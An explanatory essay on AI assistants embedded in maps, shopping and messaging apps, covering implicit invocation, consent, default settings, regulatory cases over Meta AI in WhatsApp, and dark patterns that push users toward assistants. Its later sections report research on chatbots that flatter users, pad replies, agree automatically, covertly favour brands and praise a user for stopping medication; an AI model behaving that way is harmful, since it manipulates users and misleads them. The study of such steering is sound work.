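# How AI assistants should behave inside maps, shopping and messaging apps

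## What it means for an assistant to be invoked without being asked

An embedded assistant is an AI assistant built into an app with another main purpose, such as finding a route, buying things or writing to friends. Google Maps, Amazon's store and WhatsApp all contain one. Like chatbots such as ChatGPT, it runs on a large language model, but people open the app for other reasons and find the assistant already there. This raises questions that hardly arise with a chatbot on its own website: whether using the app counts as agreeing to the assistant, how much the assistant may read, whose interests it serves, and when it should keep quiet.

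A driver who wants directions from Google Maps in the middle of a long trip can also get a suggestion for a stop. In Drive mode, the screen shows a highlight labelled "Know before you go". Tapping it opens notices about weather, delays and tolls, and tips on where to park or charge the car (Steele, 2026, *Google Maps expands Ask Maps with itineraries, list search, and appointment booking*).

In an example from Amazon, a shopper types "where are my AA batteries?" into its search bar and gets the reply that the batteries they ordered will arrive today by 5 p.m. A conventional shop search would list batteries for sale.

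A traveller gets off a plane to find eighty unread messages in a family WhatsApp group. He asks Meta AI, the assistant made by WhatsApp's owner, to summarise them in a few lines and then help him draft a reply. Nobody else in the group can see that he had the messages summarised, according to WhatsApp's *Catch up on conversations with Private Message Summaries* (2025).

Only the traveller asked an assistant for anything. The driver and the shopper encountered what may be called implicit invocation, where an assistant starts working without being asked, because of context or something the user does in an app.

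In May 2026, Amazon moved its shopping assistant from explicit to implicit invocation. The earlier assistant, Rufus, started when a customer clicked a blue and orange icon. Its successor, Alexa for Shopping, answers in the main search bar by default. Amazon vice president Daniel Rausch explained in The Star's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the shopping search bar in AI push* (2026) that the trigger depends on how the user structures the search. A request to compare espresso machines brings up a generated answer, while "pants" or "bananas" still brings up ordinary listings. Software starts the assistant based on how it classifies the phrase, without the shopper having to address it.

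A rough way to tell whether a user asked for the assistant is to imagine the app without it. If the user's action would still make sense, as typing "Compare Kindles" into a shop's search box would, the invocation is implicit. Tapping a button marked "Ask Maps" would make no sense without the assistant, so that invocation is explicit. The test becomes less clear as habits change, because someone who has learnt that the search bar answers questions, and then types one, has more or less made a request. The same query can therefore be an implicit invocation for a newcomer and an explicit one for a regular user.

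Accidental activation occurs when a smart speaker detects a wake word that no one said, or a user taps the wrong icon. The designers meant the assistant to wait for a request and would count the start as an error. Implicit invocation differs because it happens by design, even when the user did not want it. Better wake-word detection will not settle whether that design is good.

The term also does not cover features that run unseen. A spam filter can lose an important message, but it does not address or advise anyone. Amazon's shop has used machine learning for over 25 years, beginning with book recommendations, and Amazon describes search models that now infer what a customer is looking to buy. The definition excludes this kind of ranking but includes a generated overview printed above the same results. The distinction matters because an assistant makes statements a user may believe, and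 can often carry details over from other occasions or act on the user's account. The line is arguably thin, since search engines have always interpreted queries.

### From a button to a purchase

The cases can be put in order by how far the user stands from the decision to involve the assistant.

The mildest case is a visible button. *How we're reimagining Maps with Gemini* (Daniel, 2026) describes Ask Maps, the conversational assistant in Google Maps, which opens when the user taps a button with its name. Amazon's "Help Me Decide" button, however, appears once a customer has browsed several similar products without buying any. The customer still chooses whether to tap it, but the software has used their browsing record to decide when to offer help.

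An assistant can also answer a search uninvited, for example with an AI overview at the top of Amazon's results. The user was looking for something but may not have expected to receive it in this form. They can easily scroll past an answer they don't want, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on whether they notice the error.

An unprompted suggestion appears without a query from the user. Examples include the "Know before you go" highlight and Amazon's shopping guides, which appear automatically in a part of the store called "Keep shopping for".

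Background reading is harder to notice because it can happen long before the assistant helps. In an example from Amazon, a customer researches detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher on an Echo Show, the company's speaker with a screen. Later the customer types "An E07 error code is flashing on my dishwasher" into the shopping app, and the answer fits a Bosch because the system stored the make during the earlier conversation. Ask Maps also draws on past searches and saved places. Daniel describes a user who asks for a cosy table for four and gets vegan options without having mentioned food. An ambient assistant, which continuously watches or listens for moments when it might help, would do even more background reading.

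At the far end, the assistant carries out steps with effects in the world, and software that does this is usually called an agent. Amazon's Auto-Buy is a simple agent that purchases a product once the price falls to a target. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that a related feature, Scheduled Actions, can fill the cart and leave the checkout to the customer. Auto-Buy is an odd case of acting without being asked, because the customer did explicitly ask, but perhaps months earlier, since Amazon keeps the request active for six months. The customer doesn't choose the moment of purchase, which depends on when the price changes.

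The order of the steps does not directly measure harm. A wrong overview of a child's car seat could do far more damage than an unwanted T-shirt bought at the right price. One product can also occupy several steps, and Alexa for Shopping occupies all of them.

### How an embedded assistant is put together

The assistant behind the search bar or button consists of instructions from the host company (the company that runs the app), context passed from the app, a model, and tools.

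The model receives the instructions as text along with the user's words, and the user normally never sees them. They set the assistant's role, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. Any shop that answers customers through Meta's AI on WhatsApp can give it a small-scale version of these instructions. According to WhatsApp Business, the shop can supply return policies, promotion codes and links to share, and can name topics to avoid. A customer who raises one of those topics may find the answer evasive.

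Context is whatever the app adds to the request, such as the query, a location, past orders or a thread of messages. Companies make different choices about how much to add. Amazon's assistant has an account memory that can store the ages of a customer's children, the breed of their dog and a preference for organic produce, and it uses these details to answer later questions. WhatsApp adds less, as Meta (2025) describes it. A request for a summary includes only the messages that the user directed the AI to summarise. WhatsApp's system, Private Processing, handles requests in an isolated computing environment that Meta says neither it nor WhatsApp can see into.

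One or more models turn all this into an answer. Amazon says that Rufus has a router that chooses, for each query, among Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model that draws on the store's catalogue and customer reviews. Rufus also uses retrieval-augmented generation: before it answers, it fetches relevant passages from publications such as *Good Housekeeping* and gives them to the model to draw on.

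Tools are app functions that the model can call, such as looking up an order, setting a price alert, or adding an item to the cart. The model produces a structured command, and the app executes it and returns the result. The available tools limit how far along the scale an assistant can go. Without a purchasing function, it cannot buy anything, whatever its instructions are.

In a simplified account of the dishwasher question, software recognises the typed phrase as a question, and the app gathers the host's instructions and the stored detail about the Bosch. A router picks a model, the model drafts troubleshooting tips, and the app displays them. The customer sees only the phrase and the tips, so if the tips are bad, the customer has little way to tell whether the cause was outdated stored information, an instruction or a mistake by the model.

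### The parties

An embedded assistant involves at least five kinds of party, some of whom don't appear on the screen, whereas a conversation with a chatbot seems to involve only two parties.

The user wants to arrive, buy or write, while the host company writes the assistant's instructions and earns money from the app. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October 2026 that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend 50% more per order than those who do not (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*). This comparison shows why a host would like more people to use its assistant, but it does not show that the assistant causes the extra spending, since people planning a large purchase may be the most likely to consult it.

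The model developer trains the model and shapes its general conduct. Google and Meta are each both host and developer. Amazon is both for some queries but has used Anthropic's model for others, so a single answer can reflect one company's training and another's instructions.

Merchants and advertisers want the assistant to mention their goods, and some pay for it. Amazon Ads' *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) describes sponsored prompts, which are ads that invite shoppers to talk to the assistant. They appear in shopping results and on product pages, and clicking one opens a conversation about the product with Alexa for Shopping. Existing ad campaigns are automatically eligible.

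Bystanders are people whose words or data the assistant handles though they are not its users. They include the traveller's relatives and, in another of Amazon's examples, the nephew whose fifth birthday a customer asks Alexa to remember. Whether bystanders can tell that the assistant is involved depends on how the user invokes it. When someone mentions Meta AI by name in a WhatsApp chat, everyone there sees the question and the response. Side Chat, a newer feature, lets Meta AI use the content of the same conversation in a panel that only the user can see. According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI*, Private Processing protects the Side Chat exchange but not the one everyone can see.

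### What differs from a chatbot

The most obvious difference between an embedded assistant and a standalone one is that people can start using the embedded one without deciding to adopt it. An Amazon customer can become a user of Alexa for Shopping by typing a question into a search bar that has been there for years. By contrast, people have to choose to set up Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in September 2026. Mark Zuckerberg said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had done so.

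An assistant inside an app also has a narrower purpose than a general chatbot, which has to be ready for any subject. Someone with a map open probably wants to get somewhere, and that gives designers a standard of relevance that a general chatbot lacks. A tip about charging the car is relevant to a drive in a way that a remark about the driver's diet mostly isn't. But the narrow purpose may also lead people to trust the assistant more than they should, because those who rely on a map for distances could easily extend that trust to the generated advice beside it.

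A person who opens a chatbot has usually set aside a moment to read the reply. But a driver using a maps app can spare only a second or two, and someone arguing with a sister in a messaging app is focused on the argument. Any safeguard that depends on careful reading is therefore weaker in these apps.

Finally, users often have no visible conversation in which to object. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can reply, but someone who dislikes an overview above search results or a highlight on a map can usually only ignore it or look for a setting. Amazon lets customers ask its assistant what it has stored about them and correct it, which helps those who suspect an error, but the traveller's relatives have no similar option.

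None of this makes implicit invocation bad in itself. The person with the flashing E07 code might never have thought to open a shopping assistant, and benefited from getting an answer where they happened to type.

### What companies have deployed

Google launched Ask Maps in the United States and India on 12 March 2026, on Android and iOS. It answers questions using information on more than 300 million places, including reviews by Maps users. On 16 November 2026, Google announced in *Ask Maps is coming to Europe* (2026) that it was extending the service to Europe. Steele puts the number of countries at over 30, including Spain, Germany and the UK. On the same day, *New Ask Maps features to help with holiday travel and prep* (Khorasani, 2026) announced trip itineraries and a search of saved lists. Route tips and an appointment-booking service are so far available only in the US.

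Amazon introduced Rufus in 2024 and counted more than 300 million customers who used it in 2025. On 13 May 2026, it renamed the assistant Alexa for Shopping and added it to the search bar for US customers. By late October, the company was reporting more than 400 million users over the previous 12 months, a 570% year-on-year rise in interactions and more than 100 added capabilities (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). Those 12 months include a long stretch under the old name and icon, and the totals do not separate people who opened the assistant from people who typed a question and got an answer by default. Some of the growth probably reflects the new position in the search bar.

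Meta AI reached WhatsApp users in Europe in March 2025, according to Webwise, an Irish internet safety service. Some of its features run only when the user chooses them. Message summaries, announced in June 2025 for select markets, are off by default, and Side Chat, tested with a very small number of users in June 2026, opens only when someone chooses "Ask privately". WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026) reports that the Android beta added separate, named conversations with Meta AI to the chat list in November 2026. Users have less choice about the search bar, which is labelled "Ask Meta AI or Search". Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, advises that even a search for an old message goes through Meta AI and that users cannot turn Meta AI off. This has drawn regulators into a dispute over consent.

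## When using an app counts as consent to its assistant

Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. Its usual conditions are that the person knows what they are agreeing to (informed), agrees to that thing in particular rather than to a bundle (specific), can refuse without suffering for it (free), and can change their mind (revocable).

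The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has similar wording. Article 4 defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. The preamble rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity as consent. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice applied these rules to Planet49, a company that had pre-ticked the cookie box for visitors to its online lottery, and held that leaving the tick in place was not valid consent.

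By this standard, someone who opens WhatsApp to write to their sister has not consented to Meta AI. Opening the app is an affirmative action, but it indicates only that they want to write to her.

However, companies do not always need consent to use personal data lawfully. The GDPR recognises six legal grounds, including that a contract with the user requires the data use, or that the company has a legitimate interest which the user's interests do not outweigh. The GDPR governs the use of personal data and contains few rules about where a company puts a button.

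When almost everyone uses the same app, the hardest condition to judge is whether consent was freely given. About 90% of Italians use WhatsApp every month, according to figures cited by AGCM (2025), Italy's competition authority, so leaving it means losing touch with people. In a 2023 case about Facebook, the Court of Justice held that a company's dominance does not by itself invalidate consent, but that users must be able to refuse data uses the service does not need and still use the service.

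### Consent to what?

A user might agree to an assistant's presence on the screen, to its reading of their data, to its suggestions, or to its actions. Agreeing to one does not imply agreeing to the others. Someone may like having Meta AI at hand for recipes and still not want it to read the family chat. The traveller who asked for a summary of eighty messages agreed to let the assistant read them once. His relatives had not agreed to let it read their messages at all, which raises a separate problem about other people's data.

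Companies have the least reason to ask for consent before simply adding an assistant to an app. They change their apps all the time, and few users expect to be asked about each change. People with an unwanted assistant are mostly annoyed that they can't get rid of it, and an off switch would fix that even if nobody had asked them beforehand. Reading a user's information is more serious because the user can't take it back afterwards. An unwanted suggestion is a brief distraction. Actions can spend money or send messages in the user's name, so a general agreement given months earlier is rarely enough.

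The line between consenting to an assistant's presence in an app and consenting to its reading personal information is not always clear. If a search bar is also the assistant's input box, using it involves only the first kind of consent until someone types a contact's name. After that, it may involve the second as well.

### The argument for switching it on without asking

Companies rarely give a full argument for adding an assistant by default, but they and their defenders make claims that together form one. They say that users accepted terms that allow the app to change, that the assistant is part of the service, and that anyone who doesn't want it can ignore it. They also say that many people would benefit from it but would never find it in a settings menu. On this argument, the company may switch it on for everyone.

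Accepting an app's terms shows that someone wanted to use the app, but very little about whether they agreed to an assistant added later. The terms do allow the company to update its product, and it would be unreasonable to require fresh consent for changes as small as a new emoji. But someone who accepted WhatsApp's terms in 2015 could not have known about an assistant that arrived ten years later. Most people don't read terms anyway. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 participants to join a fictitious social network whose terms asked for their first-born child as payment, and 98% missed the clause.

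Whether an assistant is part of the service depends on the app. Ask Maps answers questions about places, which is what people open a map for. Meta AI answers questions about anything, and AGCM argued that it and WhatsApp are separate products because WhatsApp carries messages between people while Meta AI answers general queries, they run on different technology, and Meta also offers the assistant on its own website. In response, WhatsApp compared the assistant to other permanent features of the app, such as Channels, its broadcasting tool. The comparison has some merit, since products absorb new functions and an assistant that summarises chats is closer to messaging than one that only answers trivia questions. But when the assistant reached Europe it could not summarise group chats, according to Computing's *Meta rolls out AI on WhatsApp in Europe*, so the argument was weaker then than it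 is now.

Users can ignore an assistant that is only a button, but not one that reads in the background without their knowledge or raises the price of the app.

The point about discovery is probably the best of the four, and the customer with the faulty dishwasher illustrates it. But a single notice that the assistant exists would also solve the discovery problem, and the user could then dismiss it. If some people have never heard of a feature, that is a reason to show it to everyone once, but not to make it permanent.

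Together, the four premises make a fair case for showing people an assistant they can remove, but they don't establish that it may read anything.

### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta halted the European launch of Meta AI in 2024 over regulatory concerns and resumed it in 41 countries in spring 2025. A coloured circle appeared above the button for starting a new chat, and people searching for a chat or contact also saw AI-generated suggestions. No setting removed the circle or the suggestions. Duboust explained in *Meta's new 'optional' AI chatbot in apps like Whatsapp is proving controversial* that users could mute the conversation with Meta AI but could not disable the feature.

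WhatsApp told the BBC in April 2025 that its assistant, Meta AI, was "entirely optional". Nobody has to talk to the assistant, but users do have to have it in the app. Much of the dispute comes from applying the word "optional" to both talking to the assistant and having it.

Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group NOYB, told Duboust that the missing off switch was "a clear violation" of Meta's duty to build privacy into its products. She argued that Meta should have asked users for their consent to comply with the law. Some users also complained to a Slovak member of the European Parliament, who asked the European Commission whether the feature complied with EU rules. Sardeli's objection is stronger against the handling of data than against the icon, because it is unclear what personal data Meta AI handles for someone who never taps the icon or uses the search bar.

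She also said that Meta had not been transparent enough about how it uses people's data, and AGCM's account supports her. The opening message in the Meta AI chat told users that Meta did not use their questions to improve the AI. But other pages led to a form for objecting to that use, and Meta announced in April 2025 that people's questions to Meta AI would help train its models. AGCM provisionally concluded that Meta did seem to train on these interactions, though not on private messages between friends. Ordinary users could hardly have given informed consent to a practice that a competition authority had trouble working out.

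#### The competition cases

The main legal challenge came from competition law. Wolters Kluwer's *Did Meta Tie its AI Assistant to WhatsApp?* (2025) set out the tying theory a few weeks after the launch. Tying is when a dominant company supplies one product only together with another. Four things have to be true: the products are distinct, the company dominates the market for the main one, customers cannot get the main product without the other, and the arrangement can shut out competitors.

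The theory and the question of consent both involve whether customers can get WhatsApp without Meta AI. In its earlier decision on Facebook Marketplace, the Commission held that coercion can exist even when the customer "is not required to use" the second product. On this view, even if a company can say that it forces nobody to use the assistant, ignoring the button does not make its presence voluntary.

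AGCM opened an investigation on this theory in July 2025. It observed that Meta had made the assistant available to people who had not requested it, and that WhatsApp's users had become potential users of Meta AI almost instantly. It also worried that people would become dependent on Meta AI, which remembers what they tell it, so its answers may improve with use and switching to a competitor becomes less attractive. Withdrawing consent could therefore become harder the longer someone uses the assistant.

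Meta kept building the assistant into WhatsApp, and by November it had added an "Ask" button to the search bar and an "Ask Meta AI" command, according to Il Sole 24 Ore (2025). In October, Meta had also announced new terms banning rival general-purpose assistants from WhatsApp, and these soon became the main focus of the case. In December, AGCM ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy, as announced in AGCM's *A576* (2025). The order did not cover the Meta AI circle or the search bar.

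The Commission had opened its own investigation into the ban that month. Meta readmitted rivals in March 2026 for a fee, which the Commission considered a ban in practice. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta said it would appeal. It objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for, according to a statement quoted in ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified keeping them out, according to MLex's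 *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

The Italian case ended in the same week as the Commission's order. MLex's *Italy drops Meta AI probe; EU takes over case* (2026) reports that AGCM lost its jurisdiction when the Commission extended its investigation to Italy in April. AGCM therefore closed the case without deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong by pre-installing the assistant, and it is uncertain whether anyone will decide that. Armellini (2026) wrote in *Italy regulator drops investigation into Meta's WhatsApp AI bot* that the Commission was investigating the same issue. But the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026) describes its investigation as covering restrictions on rivals' access, and does not mention the built-in button.

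None of these decisions settles whether WhatsApp's users consented to Meta AI. Competition law protects rivals' chance to compete, and through it consumers' choice among products. Commission vice-president Teresa Ribera said that the order preserves people's choice of assistant "without that decision being made for them" (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*), but a person who wants no assistant still has the Meta AI circle on the screen.

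The Wolters Kluwer post had proposed that Meta let people either turn the assistant off or choose which company's assistant answers when they press the button. Either remedy might defeat a tying claim, but only the off switch would help someone who doesn't want an assistant. The Commission's interim order requires neither. It restores rivals' access through the interface for businesses and leaves Meta in control of the button.

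### Gmail and Microsoft 365

In the United States, a dispute over Gmail was more about the assistant reading users' messages than about its presence in the app. Two Google users sued in November 2025, claiming that Google had once let people opt in to Gemini, its AI model, in Gmail, Chat and Meet, but had then turned it on by default, which let it track their private communications without consent. Google denied wrongdoing.

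Judge Noel Wise dismissed the suit on 7 July 2026. The plaintiffs had described what Gemini "could have" accessed but had not identified anything it did access, according to Wen (2026), writing on the blog of a law firm that defends technology companies. US federal courts require a concrete injury to hear a case, and a possible one was not enough. The judge added that the plaintiffs could remove any future risk by turning off the feature. She gave them 21 days to amend and refile, according to Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

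The court therefore did not decide whether a default setting amounts to consent. The ruling does show how much an off switch can matter in court, and WhatsApp's users had none. Wise noted that the plaintiffs had not seen their data used in advertisements or personalised suggestions. But people usually cannot see what software reads in the background, so those who know the least about an assistant may find it hardest to challenge.

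In October 2024 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to the Australian Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, its office software, and raised their prices. The annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued in October 2025, alleging that Microsoft had misled about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically by presenting a choice between paying more for Copilot and cancelling. Microsoft also offered a "Classic" plan without Copilot at the old price, but subscribers found out about it only if they started to cancel. Microsoft apologised in November 2025 and offered refunds to those who moved to the Classic plan.

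If the ACCC is right, these subscribers didn't know they had an alternative, so their continued payments were poor evidence that they wanted Copilot. The legal claim is about misleading statements, so even if the ACCC wins completely, companies could still bundle an assistant with an app, provided they are honest about the alternatives.

### How strongly defaults hold

These disputes matter more because the evidence suggests that many people don't readily change settings they dislike. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan, Weber and Johnson, 2019) combined 58 studies, with 73,675 participants in total, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. This means roughly that if half of people end up with an option when they have to opt in, about three quarters do when they have to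 opt out.

The effect of defaults varied a lot between studies. It was larger for consumer choices than for environmental ones, and larger when people took the default as a recommendation or felt they already had what it offered. People could easily react in both of these ways to an assistant that appears in a familiar app.

Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. When Maier and colleagues (2022) corrected for this publication bias in a large collection of studies on nudges of all kinds, the average effect nearly vanished. But some field results on defaults are too large for publication bias to explain. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a US company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation was 86% among people hired after the change and 49% among those hired in the year before it.

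Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked people who had completed an online health survey whether they would accept invitations to further surveys. About 48% agreed when the default was no, and 96% when it was yes. These people could see the question in front of them, whereas an app's setting may be several menus away. When a company turns an assistant on by default, high usage is therefore weak evidence that people wanted it.

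### Opt-in, opt-out and being made to choose

Suppose a messaging app can read group chat messages as they arrive and keep a summary ready. The company could leave this off until users turn it on (opt-in), leave it on until they turn it off (opt-out), or ask everyone once and wait for a yes or no (a forced active choice).

Suppose an app has 1,000 users, of whom 400 would want the summaries if they thought about it and 600 would not, and half of each group never changes a setting. With opt-in, 200 people miss a feature they would have liked. With opt-out, the app reads the chats of 300 people who would have refused. If everyone answers a clear question, both errors largely disappear, but the app has to interrupt all 1,000 people to ask it.

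The better default depends on how bad each error is. If *w* is the share of users who want the feature, and an unwanted reading is *k* times as bad as a missed summary, opt-out does less harm than opt-in only when *w* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). If the errors are equally bad, a bare majority is enough. If an unwanted reading is four times as bad, at least 80% of users must want the feature for opt-out to do no more harm than opt-in. The share of people who never change settings doesn't affect this threshold, since it multiplies both errors equally, but it does affect whether asking users to choose is worthwhile. In this example, a forced choice beats opt-in if the harm of the interruption to each person is less than a fifth of the summaries' value to someone who wants them.

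Nobody knows the true values for a real app, and *k* surely differs between people, since someone who discusses a divorce by message has more to lose than someone who arranges football practice. But the formula explains why showing the assistant and letting it read messages call for different defaults. An unwanted icon is a small nuisance if people can remove it, so *k* is low and opt-out is defensible. For private messages *k* is high, and the company should ask first. WhatsApp's message summaries are off by default, which fits this reasoning.

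Asking can also reveal demand that opt-in hides. In an online experiment on organ donation, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) found that 42% agreed to be donors under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Most people were willing but hadn't acted. If asked about an assistant that reads their messages, most people might well refuse, and a company that prefers not to ask may suspect this. But when a choice is forced, people in a hurry press whatever makes the question go away. If the only buttons are "Yes" and "Not now", and the question returns every week, an eventual yes is poor evidence of consent.

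## Dark patterns that push people towards an assistant or steer them through it

A dark pattern is a design that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. One example is a weekly question whose only answers are "Yes" and "Not now". The British designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010 for tricks on websites, such as slipping an extra item into a shopper's basket.

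In 2018, Colin Gray and colleagues sorted dark patterns into five types that many researchers still use. Nagging repeats a request the user has already ignored or turned down. Obstruction makes something harder than it needs to be, such as cancelling a subscription. Sneaking hides or delays information the user would want, such as a fee. Interface interference makes one option much easier to see or choose than the others. Forced action makes people do one thing to get another, such as handing over a phone number to read an article. One design can belong to several types. For example, a question that appears every week and has no "No" button is both nagging and obstruction.

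Researchers disagree about whether a dark pattern has to be deliberate. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz reserve the term for interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. That definition is hard to apply to a language model, which may flatter people because of training that nobody designed to produce flattery. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, therefore count manipulative or deceptive behaviour as a dark pattern whether or not anyone planned it. Their definition suits research on users, who are affected either way. It also makes "dark pattern" a weaker accusation, because the term no longer implies that a company intended the behaviour.

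An app's interface can push people into using its assistant, and the assistant's replies can steer them once they are using it. Either problem can occur without the other. For example, someone may freely choose to open Meta AI and then get flattery. Pressure from the interface is easier to prove and fix than steering in the replies. A banner looks much the same to everyone, so a regulator can take a screenshot of it and the company can delete it, whereas a model's replies vary between conversations and depend on training and on instructions from the host app that users don't see.

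### Where promotion and persuasion end

Companies may advertise their own features. They do so honestly when they tell people that an assistant exists, accept a refusal, and leave the old way of doing things as easy as it was. A map app could show a single notice that users can now ask questions about places, with a button that dismisses it permanently. If the notice came back after each dismissal, it would be nagging.

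WhatsApp's search bar is a borderline case. Its label openly names Meta AI, so it deceives nobody, but people have to use the same bar to look for old messages. This is probably just promotion for users who find their messages as quickly as before, but it is interference for those who now have to get past AI suggestions first. Nobody can tell from the design alone how many users it slows down.

Ordinary persuasion gives users reasons they can examine and reject. Steering relies on something they can't see or would object to, such as a false claim, a hidden payment or pressure on their feelings. A rough test is whether a remark would still work if the user knew why the assistant made it. "Reviewers say this kettle is quieter" would still work, but "Only two left" would not if the number were invented.

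When a shopper has just chosen a kettle, the assistant might ask whether they would like to see a matching toaster. This is ordinary persuasion, because salespeople often do it and customers understand why. If the assistant instead mentions a fault that most buyers overlook and offers to reveal it in the next message, it is withholding useful information to keep the conversation going. Ending every answer with a follow-up question is somewhere in between. Each question is harmless, but together they can keep a person in the app much longer than they intended.

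### How apps push people towards AI

The most detailed study of the first problem is *Imposing AI*, by three researchers in France (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025). Over four months from September 2024, they collected 90 screenshots and descriptions of new AI features in 53 apps and programs, including WhatsApp, Instagram, Snapchat, Slack and Photoshop. Some examples came from software they used themselves, and others from colleagues, friends and people who answered open calls on Mastodon. They included only features that the company presented as AI, in products that had previously worked without generative AI.

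The researchers grouped the examples by strategy, rechecked the whole collection to see whether they could identify each strategy reliably, and compared the results with a later catalogue of deceptive patterns by Gray and colleagues.

One recurring strategy was to place AI features prominently. On LinkedIn, a messaging pop-up and a banner for an AI feature filled more than half of the interface. Notion, a note-taking app, gave AI almost a third of its toolbar. Acrobat Reader offered the same assistant in two toolbars, the menu bar, a tooltip and a prompt, and again whenever the user selected text. Many apps also gave AI features colour or animation while leaving the other icons black and white.

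Other apps repeatedly prompted people to use AI features. Photoshop opened with a pop-up about generative AI, and when the user closed it, a tooltip suggested the same feature. Where people could refuse, the button often read "maybe later" or something similar.

Snapchat's assistant appeared as a conversation in the user's list of chats. Chats with friends move down the list when nobody writes in them, but the assistant stayed at the top and users could not remove it.

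Some features got in the way of what people were already doing. In Notion, pressing the space bar could open the assistant, while other commands required a slash, a key people rarely hit by accident. Qwant, a French search engine, placed a large AI answer above its ordinary results, even though the answer took longer to appear. Strava, an exercise-tracking app, added AI comments to people's activities without an option to turn the comments off.

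Beignon and colleagues also object to how companies present AI. They argue that sparkle icons and talk of magic hide how slow or unreliable a feature is, because users have no idea how long "magic" should take. Names such as "Copilot" and "Companion" suggest a capable colleague, so users may blame a poor answer on their own instructions. This part of the study is more speculative, because a sparkle icon doesn't obstruct anyone and the researchers infer its influence from earlier writing about metaphors.

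The study is meant to help people avoid generative AI because of the energy and water it consumes, and some defaults count as harmful in it partly for that reason. Readers who don't share this concern can still accept that an unremovable AI chat at the top of a list serves Snapchat more than it serves someone who never uses it. Most of the examples are better described as pressure than as deception. Even according to the study, these designs are mostly not deceptive in the usual sense, because people know they are using AI and suffer no immediate loss such as an unintended purchase.

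A collection like this can't show how common the strategies are. The researchers gathered examples that they and their contacts happened to notice, mostly in American software, so they give no percentages. The collection also can't show whether the strategies work. A screenshot of Notion's toolbar shows where the AI button is, but not how many people press it by mistake, try it once out of curiosity, or find it useful and keep using it. Companies have the usage records that could answer this. The interfaces also change quickly, and one of the products in the collection, Skype, has since closed.

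### How assistants steer people in conversation

To identify dark patterns in conversation, Shi and colleagues started from earlier research and then examined 482 incidents involving chatbots or language models in two public databases. They identified eleven types in five categories. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented to show what each category might look like inside an app.

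| Category | Types | Possible example in a host app |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Padding, excessive flattery, simulated intimacy | A map answers "Is it open?" with four paragraphs and a question |
| Belief | Automatic agreement, ideological steering | A messaging assistant calls an angry draft to a sister perfectly fair |
| Privacy | Unprompted personal questions, profiling | A shop asks why the customer needs a pregnancy test |
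| Decisions | Favouring a brand, simulated authority | A shop recommends its own brand and conceals the reason |
| Transparency | Hidden training sources, hidden reasoning | A map invents a reason for preferring one route |

The researchers then interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 over Zoom. Each participant read eleven short scenarios. Each had two possible replies, one with a dark pattern and one without. The interviewer asked whether anything in either reply felt manipulative or deceptive, which reply the participant preferred, and who was responsible. Participants did not know in advance that one reply in each pair contained a dark pattern.

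Participants noticed some patterns far more often than others. In one scenario, a user asks what colour of light helps with sleep, and the assistant answers and then lists two lamps with prices. Of the 34 participants, 31 recognised this as manipulative. Only 19 noticed padding, 17 excessive flattery and 15 the hidden training sources. The average participant recognised about 7.5 of the eleven patterns, or 68%. The paper also gives an overall recognition rate of 82.9%, which is too high to fit that average. The higher figure may include people who agreed only after the interviewer had explained the pattern.

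People who missed a pattern often saw it as normal behaviour for an assistant, taking flattery for politeness and padding for thoroughness. Some checked only whether the reply contained the answer, and others felt uneasy but trusted the model anyway. One participant found it "heart-warming" when an assistant praised a user for stopping their medication, and felt deceived only after reading the more careful reply beside it.

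Participants still preferred the manipulative reply in 18% of the cases where they recognised the manipulation. Some liked the compliments. One preferred an assistant that summarised a paywalled article, but admitted this was probably bad for society. Product recommendations were the least popular, and only one of the 31 people who recognised the lamp advertisement preferred it.

These results probably overstate how well people notice steering in everyday life, since users of a real assistant don't see an honest version of the same reply next to it. The lamp scenario is also hard to apply to a shop. Product links look out of place in a general chatbot's answer about sleep, but customers expect them in Amazon's search bar, so the cue that alerted nearly everyone in the study would be missing. An assistant steering customers there would need to hide why it chose those two lamps.

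#### A catalogue of 37 patterns

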